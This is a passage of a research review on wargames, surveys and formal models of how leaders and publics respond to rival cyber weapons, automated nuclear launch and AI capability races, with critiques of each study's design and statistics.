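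Schneider and colleagues have better evidence of overconfidence in the way players treated the two handouts. Players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's, although the descriptions were almost identical. Some exposed teams planned to repair a weakness that nobody knew how to fix. Many players also thought the attack was unlikely to escalate the crisis because it was covert, despite the warning that Other State might trace it. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people also overestimated cyber capabilities and underestimated vulnerabilities. They also draw on a theory that people in danger crave certainty and so convince themselves they have it.

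Even so, the handouts differed in the kind of evidence they gave. The exploit handout gave the team its own side's assessment that an attack would probably work, while the vulnerability handout gave an intelligence report about what Other State believed. A team could reasonably trust the report less, since the spies might be wrong about Other State's belief and Other State might be wrong about its weapon.

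Schneider and colleagues also argue that the exploit encouraged attacks on nuclear forces by other means. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, had warned that cyber attacks on nuclear command could undermine deterrence and make war more likely. One reason they gave is that access to an enemy's network may not last, which tempts a state to back that access with military threats while it can. Twenty-three teams in scenario 2 wrote that they would attack Other State's nuclear forces with aircraft, special forces or other non-cyber means, and 19 of them also planned the cyber attack.

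Some of that overlap would be expected by chance. About 60 percent of all teams planned the cyber attack, so around 14 of the 23 would have included it even if the two choices were unrelated. The pattern is consistent with the exploit emboldening people, but it compares teams by what they chose to do, and aggressive teams that already wanted to disarm Other State would naturally choose both.

A researcher could test the effect of certainty directly by giving every team an exploit with the same estimated chance of success and randomising how sure the analysts are of that estimate. Schneider and colleagues suggest varying the exploit in future work, and the Hoover Institution has put the game's script and handouts online, so other researchers could reuse them.

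### When would a state reveal a hidden weapon?

A state with a secret weapon can show it to its rival instead of using it. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 CSIS study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, analyses when this makes sense in a crisis. It applies a mathematical model of bargaining between an aggressor and a defender to historical cases and imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea. The study was not an experiment and had no participants, so its results are deductions about what rational states should do.

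In the model, revealing a weapon is rational in three situations. A much stronger state can reveal one instead of using force, to correct a rival that has underestimated it. When the two sides are about equal, a defender can do it to make a reckless aggressor reconsider the risks. A state whose army has performed badly in another war can do it to stop rivals from lowering their estimate of its strength. In the imagined Taiwan crisis, for example, the United States might demonstrate a new technology instead of sending more aircraft carriers.

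All three depend on the rival noticing the weapon and drawing the intended conclusion. Jensen and colleagues stress that a government would need to know how the other side's intelligence services and leaders think, and they warn that a badly judged disclosure could cause escalation or give an adversary time to prepare a defence. A rival might also suspect a bluff. And if the weapon threatens the rival's nuclear forces, understanding it accurately might frighten the rival into acting. A model that assumes a rational response cannot show how often people actually respond rationally.

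The argument for disclosure is weakest for the kind of weapon in the International Crisis Wargame. A state that reveals how it can break into a rival's nuclear command system gives the rival a chance to fix the flaw. It therefore has a strong reason to keep the exploit secret, and the rival may enter a crisis trusting a deterrent that no longer works. None of the game's four conditions reproduces that situation, because every vulnerable team learned of its vulnerability from its own spies. If the exploit were secret, the vulnerable side would behave like a team with no vulnerability, while the other side would know about the flaw.

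### What carries over to AI?

Cyber weapons and AI are both hard for outsiders to see. According to War on the Rocks, states often can't tell what cyber capabilities an adversary has, where it has planted malicious software, or whether an intrusion is meant for spying or attack. States also can't be sure how well their own cyber weapons or AI will work in a war, since they can rarely test them against a real enemy. If people are inclined to trust their own secret weapons and discount a rival's, they may well do the same with AI.

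Teams in the game also knew which system the exploit would attack and what would happen if it worked. A government that doesn't know its rival's AI capability may not know which of its own forces are at risk, or whether any are. The vulnerability-only teams are the closest match to a state facing a superior rival, but they had received a specific warning, so their restraint is weak evidence of how people react to a danger they can't describe.

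States may also feel less pressure to use an AI advantage quickly than to use a cyber weapon. Access to a rival's network can disappear overnight if the rival updates its software, so a state with access has a reason to use it soon. An AI advantage is spread across many systems and would usually outlast a single crisis. A state might still fear losing its lead, but over months rather than hours. The exception is AI that finds software flaws, because a rival's update can make each flaw useless just as quickly.

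Disclosure should also be easier with AI capabilities than with cyber exploits. A state can demonstrate what a model does without publishing the model, whereas demonstrating an exploit may reveal the flaw it uses. Rivals would still learn that the AI capability is achievable, and might copy it sooner.

The design of a nuclear force's network could matter more than any of these differences. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the same cyber weapon can be dangerous in different ways depending on the network it attacks. Some networks route everything through a few large hubs, which makes them efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down the rest. Others have many small nodes with several routes between them, so they keep working when parts fail. Networks also differ in whether nuclear forces share equipment with conventional ones.

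| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Deliberate nuclear use most likely | Most resilient, but costly and inefficient |
| Nuclear and conventional systems shared | Inadvertent nuclear use most likely | Accidental nuclear use most likely |

Deliberate nuclear use is part of a state's strategy. Inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war, for example when an attack on a shared radar looks like the start of a nuclear strike. Accidental use happens without anyone choosing it. Schneider links deliberate use to certainty, because an attacker who knows that one attack will disable the enemy's nuclear network has a reason to strike first. She links inadvertent and accidental use to uncertainty about what an attack will affect.

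This limits what can be concluded from the 2023 results. An exploit that stops every launch at once requires a centralised network, and Schneider expects confident attackers to be the main danger there. Against a dispersed network, an attacker would have less reason for confidence, and the risk might come from confusion instead. A finding that certainty is more dangerous than uncertainty could therefore hold for centralised networks but not for dispersed ones.

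Modern militaries collect warning data from many satellites, aircraft and ground stations, so losing one sensor matters less than it used to, and machine learning can help fill the gaps. But machine learning works best when the data flow into a few large processing centres, which often serve both conventional and nuclear missions. In Schneider's scheme, that combination favours inadvertent escalation. The centres are also tempting targets, because a successful attack on them could blind a state just before a nuclear strike.

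Schneider is most worried about attackers who corrupt the data but leave the centre running. If operators don't understand how an algorithm reached its warning, a few false inputs could make them distrust everything on their screens. Neither the International Crisis Wargame nor the CSIS game varied this kind of uncertainty about one's own AI. Her argument comes from network theory rather than an experiment, and she notes that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

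Wargames can test part of the theory. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* used two moves and fixed rules for the consequences. One set of treatments varied the structure of the early-warning network, and another varied cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear platforms. A version for AI could keep the network the same and vary whether players learn that a rival may have tampered with the data behind their own warning system.

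## How do people respond when a rival hands decisions to AI?

Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame hoped to deter an attack by announcing that they had automated their nuclear launch, but they had no live opponent to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a similar announcement on the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs). Automation made the public more likely to expect nuclear use and MPs somewhat more willing to back down. In other experiments, security professionals hesitated when AI ran an attack on their country, and were more inclined to retaliate when a rival's AI killed by mistake. These studies all varied what AI did rather than how much people knew about it, so their results bear on uncertainty only indirectly.

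### A threat that a computer carries out

A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the target can retaliate in kind. Strategists often compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear launch could make a threat believable in the same way. A leader might lose their nerve at the last moment, but a computer doesn't take retaliation into account unless someone programs it to. Putting missiles on alert or letting junior officers launch them also raises the risk of a launch, but a person still has to decide to fire.

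The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system is a partial precedent for handing decisions to AI. If it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also help an aggressor.

The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Every participant also read a comparison of Russia's and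 NATO's forces and was told that the war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, as a measure of the threat's credibility. They rated how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining NATO strikes that crossed the line, with greater opposition indicating a more effective threat. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back.

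Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses before collecting data and ran three surveys. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Text says who makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | Up 12.3 points | Significantly higher | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
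| Willingness to back down | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Significantly higher | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

### What moved the public?

In 2023, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing the red line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin did. With about 400 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gap runs from about 4 to 14 percentage points. Strong opposition was one end of a seven-point scale, and overall support for crossing the line stayed between 42 and 47 percent, so automation may have strengthened existing opposition more than it turned supporters into opponents. The difference across the whole scale was also statistically significant, though less clearly than the effect on credibility.

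The 2023 wording may have exaggerated the contrast. It told people either that Putin would make the final decision, which reminds them that he could change his mind, or that a computer would, which rules out any human override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed both sentences in 2024, and automation still made the threat more credible, so those sentences don't explain the effect. Their *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) reports an increase of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, which fits the 2024 survey. The effect on willingness to back down was no longer significant, but that alone does not show that the new wording weakened it.

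Even the milder text changed more than who would launch. A leader who hands nuclear weapons to a computer may seem more reckless or determined, and participants could reasonably expect such a leader to use the weapons. That inference may be part of why tying one's hands works, but if so, the effect doesn't depend only on people believing that computers are indifferent to retaliation. The text also specified AI, so the surveys can't show whether a simple automatic trigger would have been just as frightening. A third version of the threat, with a fixed mechanical trigger, could test this.

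Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that automation would work against Russia by making people see the country as a greater threat, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. The 2023 survey found no significant effect on any of these. They suggest this is probably because a nuclear threat of any kind had already pushed the answers close to the end of the scale.

*Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the article by Schwartz and Horowitz, explains that every participant first read a scenario in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. When participants then read an explicit nuclear threat, perceived threat and support for military spending rose, and support for disarmament fell. However, the vague warning always came first, so the change could partly reflect people answering the same questions a second time. The comparison between Putin and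 the computer doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

### Would backing down make Britain safer?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could add to the pressure to back down. But an accident can happen whether or not NATO strikes. Someone deciding whether to cross the red line needs to know how much danger crossing it would add:

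added danger = P(nuclear use if NATO strikes) − P(nuclear use if NATO holds back).

In 2023, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after a NATO strike by 12.3 points, and the perceived chance of accidental use without a strike by slightly more. Taken at face value, these answers mean that holding back would protect Britain about equally well whether Putin or the computer made the decision. On average, then, automation made people more willing to back down, but they didn't expect backing down to protect them any better than it would if Putin were deciding.

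This calculation is rough because the surveys did not ask how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons deliberately even if NATO held back. People might also want to end a crisis simply because it feels out of control, without comparing the two risks. Still, the result suggests that something besides the threat's credibility influenced people. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that credibility accounts for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Such estimates are fragile because the researchers randomised the threat, not people's beliefs.

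### Why did MPs give way to a threat they found no more credible?

The 117 MPs, an elite sample (participants who hold relevant office), each read both nuclear threats in random order. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent if Putin controlled the launch and 39.1 percent if a computer did. The significance levels of the survey's other comparisons suggest a standard error of about two points. If this comparison was about as precise, it rules out an effect anywhere near the public's 12 points. Jordan and colleagues found that effects shrink in repeated designs, but by far too little to explain the difference between the MPs and the public.

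MPs were nevertheless about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten MPs (p ≈ 0.02). On the full seven-point scale, the shift was 0.18 points (p ≈ 0.04). Because the survey had three main outcomes, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, which neither result meets. The 2024 public survey, which used the same wording and had nine times as many people, found no significant effect on backing down. The MPs' shift could well be real, since Schwartz and Horowitz predicted its direction in advance, but it is weaker evidence than the finding about the public's beliefs on nuclear use.

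If it is real, the MPs' beliefs don't explain it. The MPs put the chance of an accident at 26.3 percent with Putin in control and 28.2 percent with a computer. Crossing the line would therefore add about 12 percentage points of danger with Putin in control and 11 with a computer.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, which is unfamiliar and can't be reasoned with. The MPs may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome because a catastrophe was possible and the odds were unclear. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires.

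The comparison doesn't quite work. If nuclear war were infinitely bad, a 38.5 percent chance of it would be reason enough to give way to Putin, so MPs should have backed down equally in both cases. If the harm is finite, being unsure of the odds changes nothing for someone who weighs harms by their probability. For example, an MP might be confident that the chance is 39 percent with Putin in control, but think it could be 9 or 69 percent with the computer in control and have no idea which. The overall chance is still 39 percent in both cases. Uncertainty can explain the shift only if MPs dislike unknown odds in themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Many people do, but the survey did not ask MPs how confident they were in their estimates.

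Schwartz and Horowitz's other explanation is political cover rather than uncertainty. MPs may have felt that voters would forgive a retreat more easily if Britain faced an unprecedented machine rather than a familiar threat. A researcher could test this by telling half of the MPs that their party would vote in secret, which should weaken the effect if political cover explains it.

### Adding uncertainty about the rival's system

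Schwartz and Horowitz kept uncertainty low in the surveys so they could compare strong forms of both threats. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the group given the automated threat also read that the launch system was switched on. The researchers left the role of uncertainty to later research.

Real governments would rarely have such confirmation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state is likely to share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state could also bluff, gaining the leverage of automation without the danger. They think a claim of automation would be more believable from a country losing a war or an autocrat known to distrust the army. They also say their results suggest that a reasonable chance of automation could be enough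 to make a rival consider backing down. This is plausible, but none of their participants faced that uncertainty.

Testing it would take one more version of the scenario. The agencies would confirm that Putin had given the order and announced an automated system, but would say that they could not tell whether he had switched it on and put the chance at 50 percent. The rest of the text would stay the same. If people simply weighed the two possibilities, their estimate of nuclear use would be halfway between the estimates for the confirmed threats. Using the 2023 result,

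expected rise over the human-controlled threat = 0.5 × 12.3 ≈ 6 points.

A rise well above 6 points would mean that possible automation frightens people almost as much as confirmed automation, while a rise close to zero would mean that they treat an unconfirmed system as a bluff. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 30 points, a survey of 1,200 people split equally into three groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a departure of about 5 points from the halfway mark. That is just enough to be useful, and the sample would not be much larger than the one from 2024.

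This version still combines a lower probability of automation with poor evidence about it. A fourth group could read that Russia had installed the system at exactly half of its missile bases and would choose a base by lot. The chance of facing a computer would again be 50 percent, but participants would know the odds. If participants were more willing to back down when the agencies were guessing, that would be direct evidence of the ambiguity aversion that might explain the MPs' answers. The story is contrived, so a researcher would have to check that participants believed it.

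The result would matter for policy. If people give way to a rival's unconfirmed claim that it has automated its decisions, aggressors have a reason to announce systems that don't exist, and target states have a strong reason to invest in checking whether the systems are real. If people dismiss unconfirmed claims, a government that wants the leverage has to build a system and prove that it is real, perhaps by demonstrating it.

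### When a rival's AI kills by mistake

The British participants were deciding how to respond to a threat Russia had not yet carried out. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with US national security experts to study what happens once a rival's AI has done harm.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg asked security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon kills American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. The researchers conclude that security professionals are less forgiving of machines than of people who make similar mistakes.

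Experts might also respond more harshly because they blame the government for choosing to deploy an unreliable weapon. Or they might see retaliation as more useful against AI, because a commander can discipline a careless operator, but a software fault could be present in every copy of the weapon. If people want to punish recklessness, a rival could reduce the risk of retaliation by showing that it had tested the system carefully, but if they fear a repeat, it would do better to withdraw the weapon at once.

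Another limitation is that the experts knew the deaths were accidental. A real government would probably have to work out whether the AI had malfunctioned, its operators had misused it, or the rival had ordered the attack and was now blaming the software, which may be the hardest part of such a crisis. People who are less forgiving of AI accidents might also be less willing to believe that an accident happened. An experiment could test this by adding a third group who read that investigators could not yet determine the cause.

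The other experiment varied who analysed the intelligence before a decision on military action. Experts were less likely to act when AI had done the analysis than when people had. This is evidence about trust in one's own AI, and it suggests that AI analysis makes decision-makers more cautious. In a research summary for the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, Lin-Greenberg notes that theories of international conflict often rest on how leaders perceive a rival's behaviour. The two results suggest that AI can affect those perceptions in opposite ways, by making leaders doubt what they learn about a rival and by leading them to judge the rival's mistakes more severely.

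### An election under attack

Christopher Whyte studied a simulated attack that was already under way but had not killed anyone. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where he teaches, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part in a simulation of foreign interference in their own country's election. In the control version, all the attackers were human hackers. In another, hackers used AI as a tactical aid. In the most extreme version, participants learned that a "strategic" AI was directing the whole operation.

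Professionals who faced the strategic AI doubted their training, hesitated to act and asked for more intelligence. Those who faced human hackers, with or without AI assistance, mostly followed their training. Their responses therefore seem to have depended on who was in charge of the attack, not on whether it involved AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) describes the same pattern among decision-makers from across the United States.

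The requests for intelligence bear most directly on what people do when they don't know a rival's capability. These professionals tried to learn more before acting, like the uninformed players in the CSIS game, who used diplomacy partly to learn about Purple's AI. However, uncertainty was part of their response rather than the treatment, so Whyte could show that a strategic AI made people less sure, but not that being less sure made them hesitate. They might also have hesitated because their training had no procedure for such an attack, in which case any sufficiently strange threat would have had the same effect.

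Whyte's later study, *Bolts from the blue*, reports two large simulations with military and policy professionals. The simulations compared no AI, AI that supported decisions and AI with the authority to make them. Participants again hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. Whyte argues that familiarity alone would not prevent this, because people are unsure what the system can do, who commands it and who is morally responsible for its actions. The VCU Wilder School's account of the study describes the unfamiliar AI as one of the officials' own tools. If so, people may hesitate around any AI that makes decisions, whichever side it is on, and the election result may be weak evidence about how people respond to rivals in particular.

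A small number of professionals, who believed that AI would eventually replace their profession altogether, did not hesitate when they faced the strategic AI. They took risks and ignored their training. Whyte calls this the "Great Machine" problem, after the habit of believing that a single technology can transform everything. He cites the 1930s, when people hoped that radio waves would produce death rays before engineers used them for radar.

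The finding is worrying but tentative, because Whyte randomly assigned the type of attack but not participants' beliefs about AI. People who expect AI to replace them may also be younger, more willing to take risks or less attached to their jobs, and any of these could make them reckless. This group was also small. If it made up a tenth of 700 people, each version of the scenario would have had about 23 of them, enough to reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.8 standard deviations. To test whether the belief itself causes recklessness, a researcher could randomly assign people to read a persuasive article arguing either that AI will replace security professionals or that it will assist them.

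How much training helps is also unclear. Whyte reports in the article that the restraining effect depended on how much training people had. According to the university's account, experience and education affected responses to the AI-assisted attack but not to the strategic AI.

### Harsher, more cautious or more willing to yield?

People yielded a little in the British surveys, became cautious in Whyte's simulation and favoured a harsher response in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's accident scenario. These results are compatible because the participants faced different stages of a conflict. The British respondents could still avoid the harm by holding back. Whyte's professionals had to respond to an attack of unknown extent, and the American experts had to decide how to respond to deaths that had already happened.

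The belief that AI is harder to control and more likely to make mistakes could help explain all these responses. It gives people a reason not to provoke the AI, to learn more before they act, and to blame a government whose AI kills someone. The British public expected more accidents from an automated system. The MPs did not, yet they were the ones who became more willing to back down in a survey with the milder wording, so this belief can't be the whole explanation.

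The studies also count different things as restraint. Hesitating usually leaves a government free to act later, while conceding Estonia would be hard to reverse. Caution is not always safer, either. The professionals in Whyte's study had trained to act quickly under uncertainty, and delay could let interference succeed before election day. In a nuclear crisis, the same delay might allow time to discover a false alarm.

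People who oppose missile and air strikes might still favour sanctions or other military help for Estonia. In the 2023 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz asked separately about military action that would not cross the red line. Support for that also fell when Putin's warning became an explicit nuclear threat, which looks more like yielding to the threat than choosing weapons carefully. But the vague warning always came first in this comparison, which also combined the human-controlled and automated threats.

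No experiment has yet compared the stages of a crisis directly. A researcher could present security professionals with the same rival and weapon, and randomly vary whether AI or a human controls the weapon and whether the decision comes before any harm or after a fatal accident. Suppose AI lowered support for force by 9 points before the accident and raised it by 9 points afterwards. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that interaction, the experiment would need about 240 people for each of the four versions, or 970 in all, more than even Whyte recruited.

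## Does learning who is ahead in AI make people race, cooperate or attack?

None of the participants in those experiments learned which country had the better AI. In theory, that knowledge could lead a government to race, cooperate or attack, depending on how large the gap is, how hostile the rivals are and what they expect AI to do. Experiments have tested only parts of this question. In a survey published in 2019, a warning about war made Americans less keen on military AI, but the researchers varied arguments, not facts about who was ahead. The closest test with real facts involved Italian firms. Those that learned how many competitors used AI or robots planned to use more robots, but did not clearly change their plans for AI.

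### Why knowing the gap can raise or lower the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 after a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

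Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

A team with a narrow lead has to cut corners to keep it. A team that knows only its own capability, x, can't base its choice on the size of the gap. In a race between two such teams, each chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

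For example, suppose e = 1, µ = 2 and the leader's capability is 1.6. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If both teams learn that the runner-up's capability is 1.5, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If they learn that it is 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to the maximum of 1 and the risk falls to zero.

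Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues stress that complete ignorance is safest, but that requires teams not to know even their own capability, which an intelligence service can hardly arrange. For a government deciding whether to spy on a rival, or to open its own laboratories to inspection, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, where information can either raise or lower the danger. A reckless winner emerges only if both teams are weak when each knows only its own capability, but being close in capability is enough to produce one when they also know each other's.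 If µ is large, two close teams are more common than two weak ones, so openness is more dangerous.

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95 percent chance if m is 6. When luck matters a great deal, cutting safety gains a state little, so the news that a rival is close is less alarming. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6. Above that it is riskier, although the two risks are nearly equal, at about 49 percent, in the limit where the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues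 expect decisiveness to rise as the route to a technology becomes clearer, so openness that is safe early in a race may become dangerous near the end.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, some of which fit it better than others. After Sputnik showed that a close rival was ahead, the United States sped up its own satellite programme. The missile race of the 1950s is harder to explain. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without offering proof, the US Air Force believed them, and the United States built missiles quickly. The researchers suggest that solid evidence of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the build-up. But by 1961 the Americans had learned that they were ahead, by 40 missiles to 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have slowed the build-up.

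A large, well-known capability gap may not calm bitter enemies. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

The gap between rivals also affects what they can agree on. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap. Rivals who misjudge the gap might therefore reject a deal that would suit both, or sign one that soon collapses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds that shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control,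 could create conditions for cooperation.

These models are a rough guide to what an experiment should find. When capabilities are public, both sides know the gap and know that the other knows it, but in a survey or a wargame with a scripted rival, usually only one side learns something. None of the scenarios in the table covers a government that secretly discovers it is far ahead and can relax without telling anyone.

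### When would the news lead to an attack?

The danger in the race models is an accident. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) instead examine when a state would use force over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They think the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

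According to Clark's (2025) summary of the paper in *Import AI 430*, the pressure to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state to develop it.

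Learning that one is ahead could therefore be more dangerous than learning that one is behind, although in Intelligence Rising it was the runner-up that sometimes attacked. The same news may also affect leaders differently depending on how much they think AI matters. Hearing that a rival is a year ahead would be a commercial worry to a leader who sees AI as ordinary software, but might be an emergency to one who expects it to decide the balance of power. An experiment would need to vary the lead and a briefing on AI's importance independently to separate these reactions, because varying only the lead would average them.

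Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a rival finishes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does. By that logic, how close a rival's AI project is to completion may alarm leaders more than how far ahead it is.

*Demonstrating Restraint* lists three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can bring decisive superiority at all, that the United States is on course to get it, and that it would use it to threaten their survival. The perceived danger is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

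P(threat) = P(possible) × P(US gets it) × P(US uses it that way).

If an adversary puts each of the three probabilities at 50 percent, the perceived danger is 12.5 percent. Learning for certain that the United States will get such an advantage, if one is possible, would only double the danger to 25 percent. Evidence of American restraint that halved the last probability would cancel the increase.

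*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of great-power war unless its adversaries don't realise how much is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. If so, a close race would discourage attack but encourage both sides to neglect safety. An experiment that asked participants only whether to strike might therefore find that news of a narrow gap lowers the risk of war, but miss that it also raises the risk of accidents.

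There are good reasons to doubt that any such news would start a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to prompt an attack, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss the idea as science fiction, making them less likely to start a preventive war but also slower to guard against AI that escapes control. But a dramatic breakthrough might change policymakers' minds, and only one government would need to be convinced for a war to start.

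### An experiment with arguments instead of facts

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked together on information equivalence, published an early experiment on American attitudes to an AI arms race with China. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. (GovAI was then a research programme at Oxford.) The control group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

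- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

The 2,000 respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

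On average, people weakly agreed with both, and the articles mostly made little difference, except that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment. GovAI reports this fall as "27%" without saying whether that means percentage points, a proportion or something else. Its *Appendix C* gives missing answers and correlations for this experiment but no effect sizes. For some of the survey's other experiments, GovAI reports effects as points on the answer scale, so the figure may well be 0.27 of a scale point. That would be a modest shift, whereas a fall of 27 percentage points would be extraordinary for one short article.

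It is also unclear what in the Musk article caused the effect. The Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war but had no clear effect. Perhaps people trusted Musk more on the subject, or his message was blunter, or the appeal to common humanity distracted from the warning. The effect could also be due to chance, since testing three messages on two policies gives six chances of finding one.

GovAI reports that people who read the Musk article were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation between the two answers was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, a difference that could easily arise by chance with about 500 people in each.

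None of the articles gave figures on either country's capability, so the experiment shows how people respond to arguments about a race rather than to learning who is winning it. Even the control group read that a race was beginning, so the experiment had no group that hadn't heard of one.

A separate part of the survey did ask about capability. Half the respondents, chosen at random, rated American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half rated Chinese research. About 46 percent rated American research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 percent for Chinese research. Yet by measures such as AI companies and conference papers, the United States ranked first in the world and China second. GovAI worried that exaggerating China's capability could increase tensions, and called for research on how factual information about both countries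 would affect opinion.

### Room for facts to change minds

Many Americans still aren't sure who is ahead in AI, and the rest disagree. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal and 33 percent weren't sure. A message that America was ahead would be news to about 87 percent of the public, and a message that China was ahead to about 63 percent.

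The poll doesn't show that believing America is ahead makes people want to keep that lead. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think that America is ahead (17 percent against 9) and that leading is extremely or very important (54 percent against 34). Men differ from women in the same way. But party loyalty, patriotism or interest in technology could easily produce both opinions.

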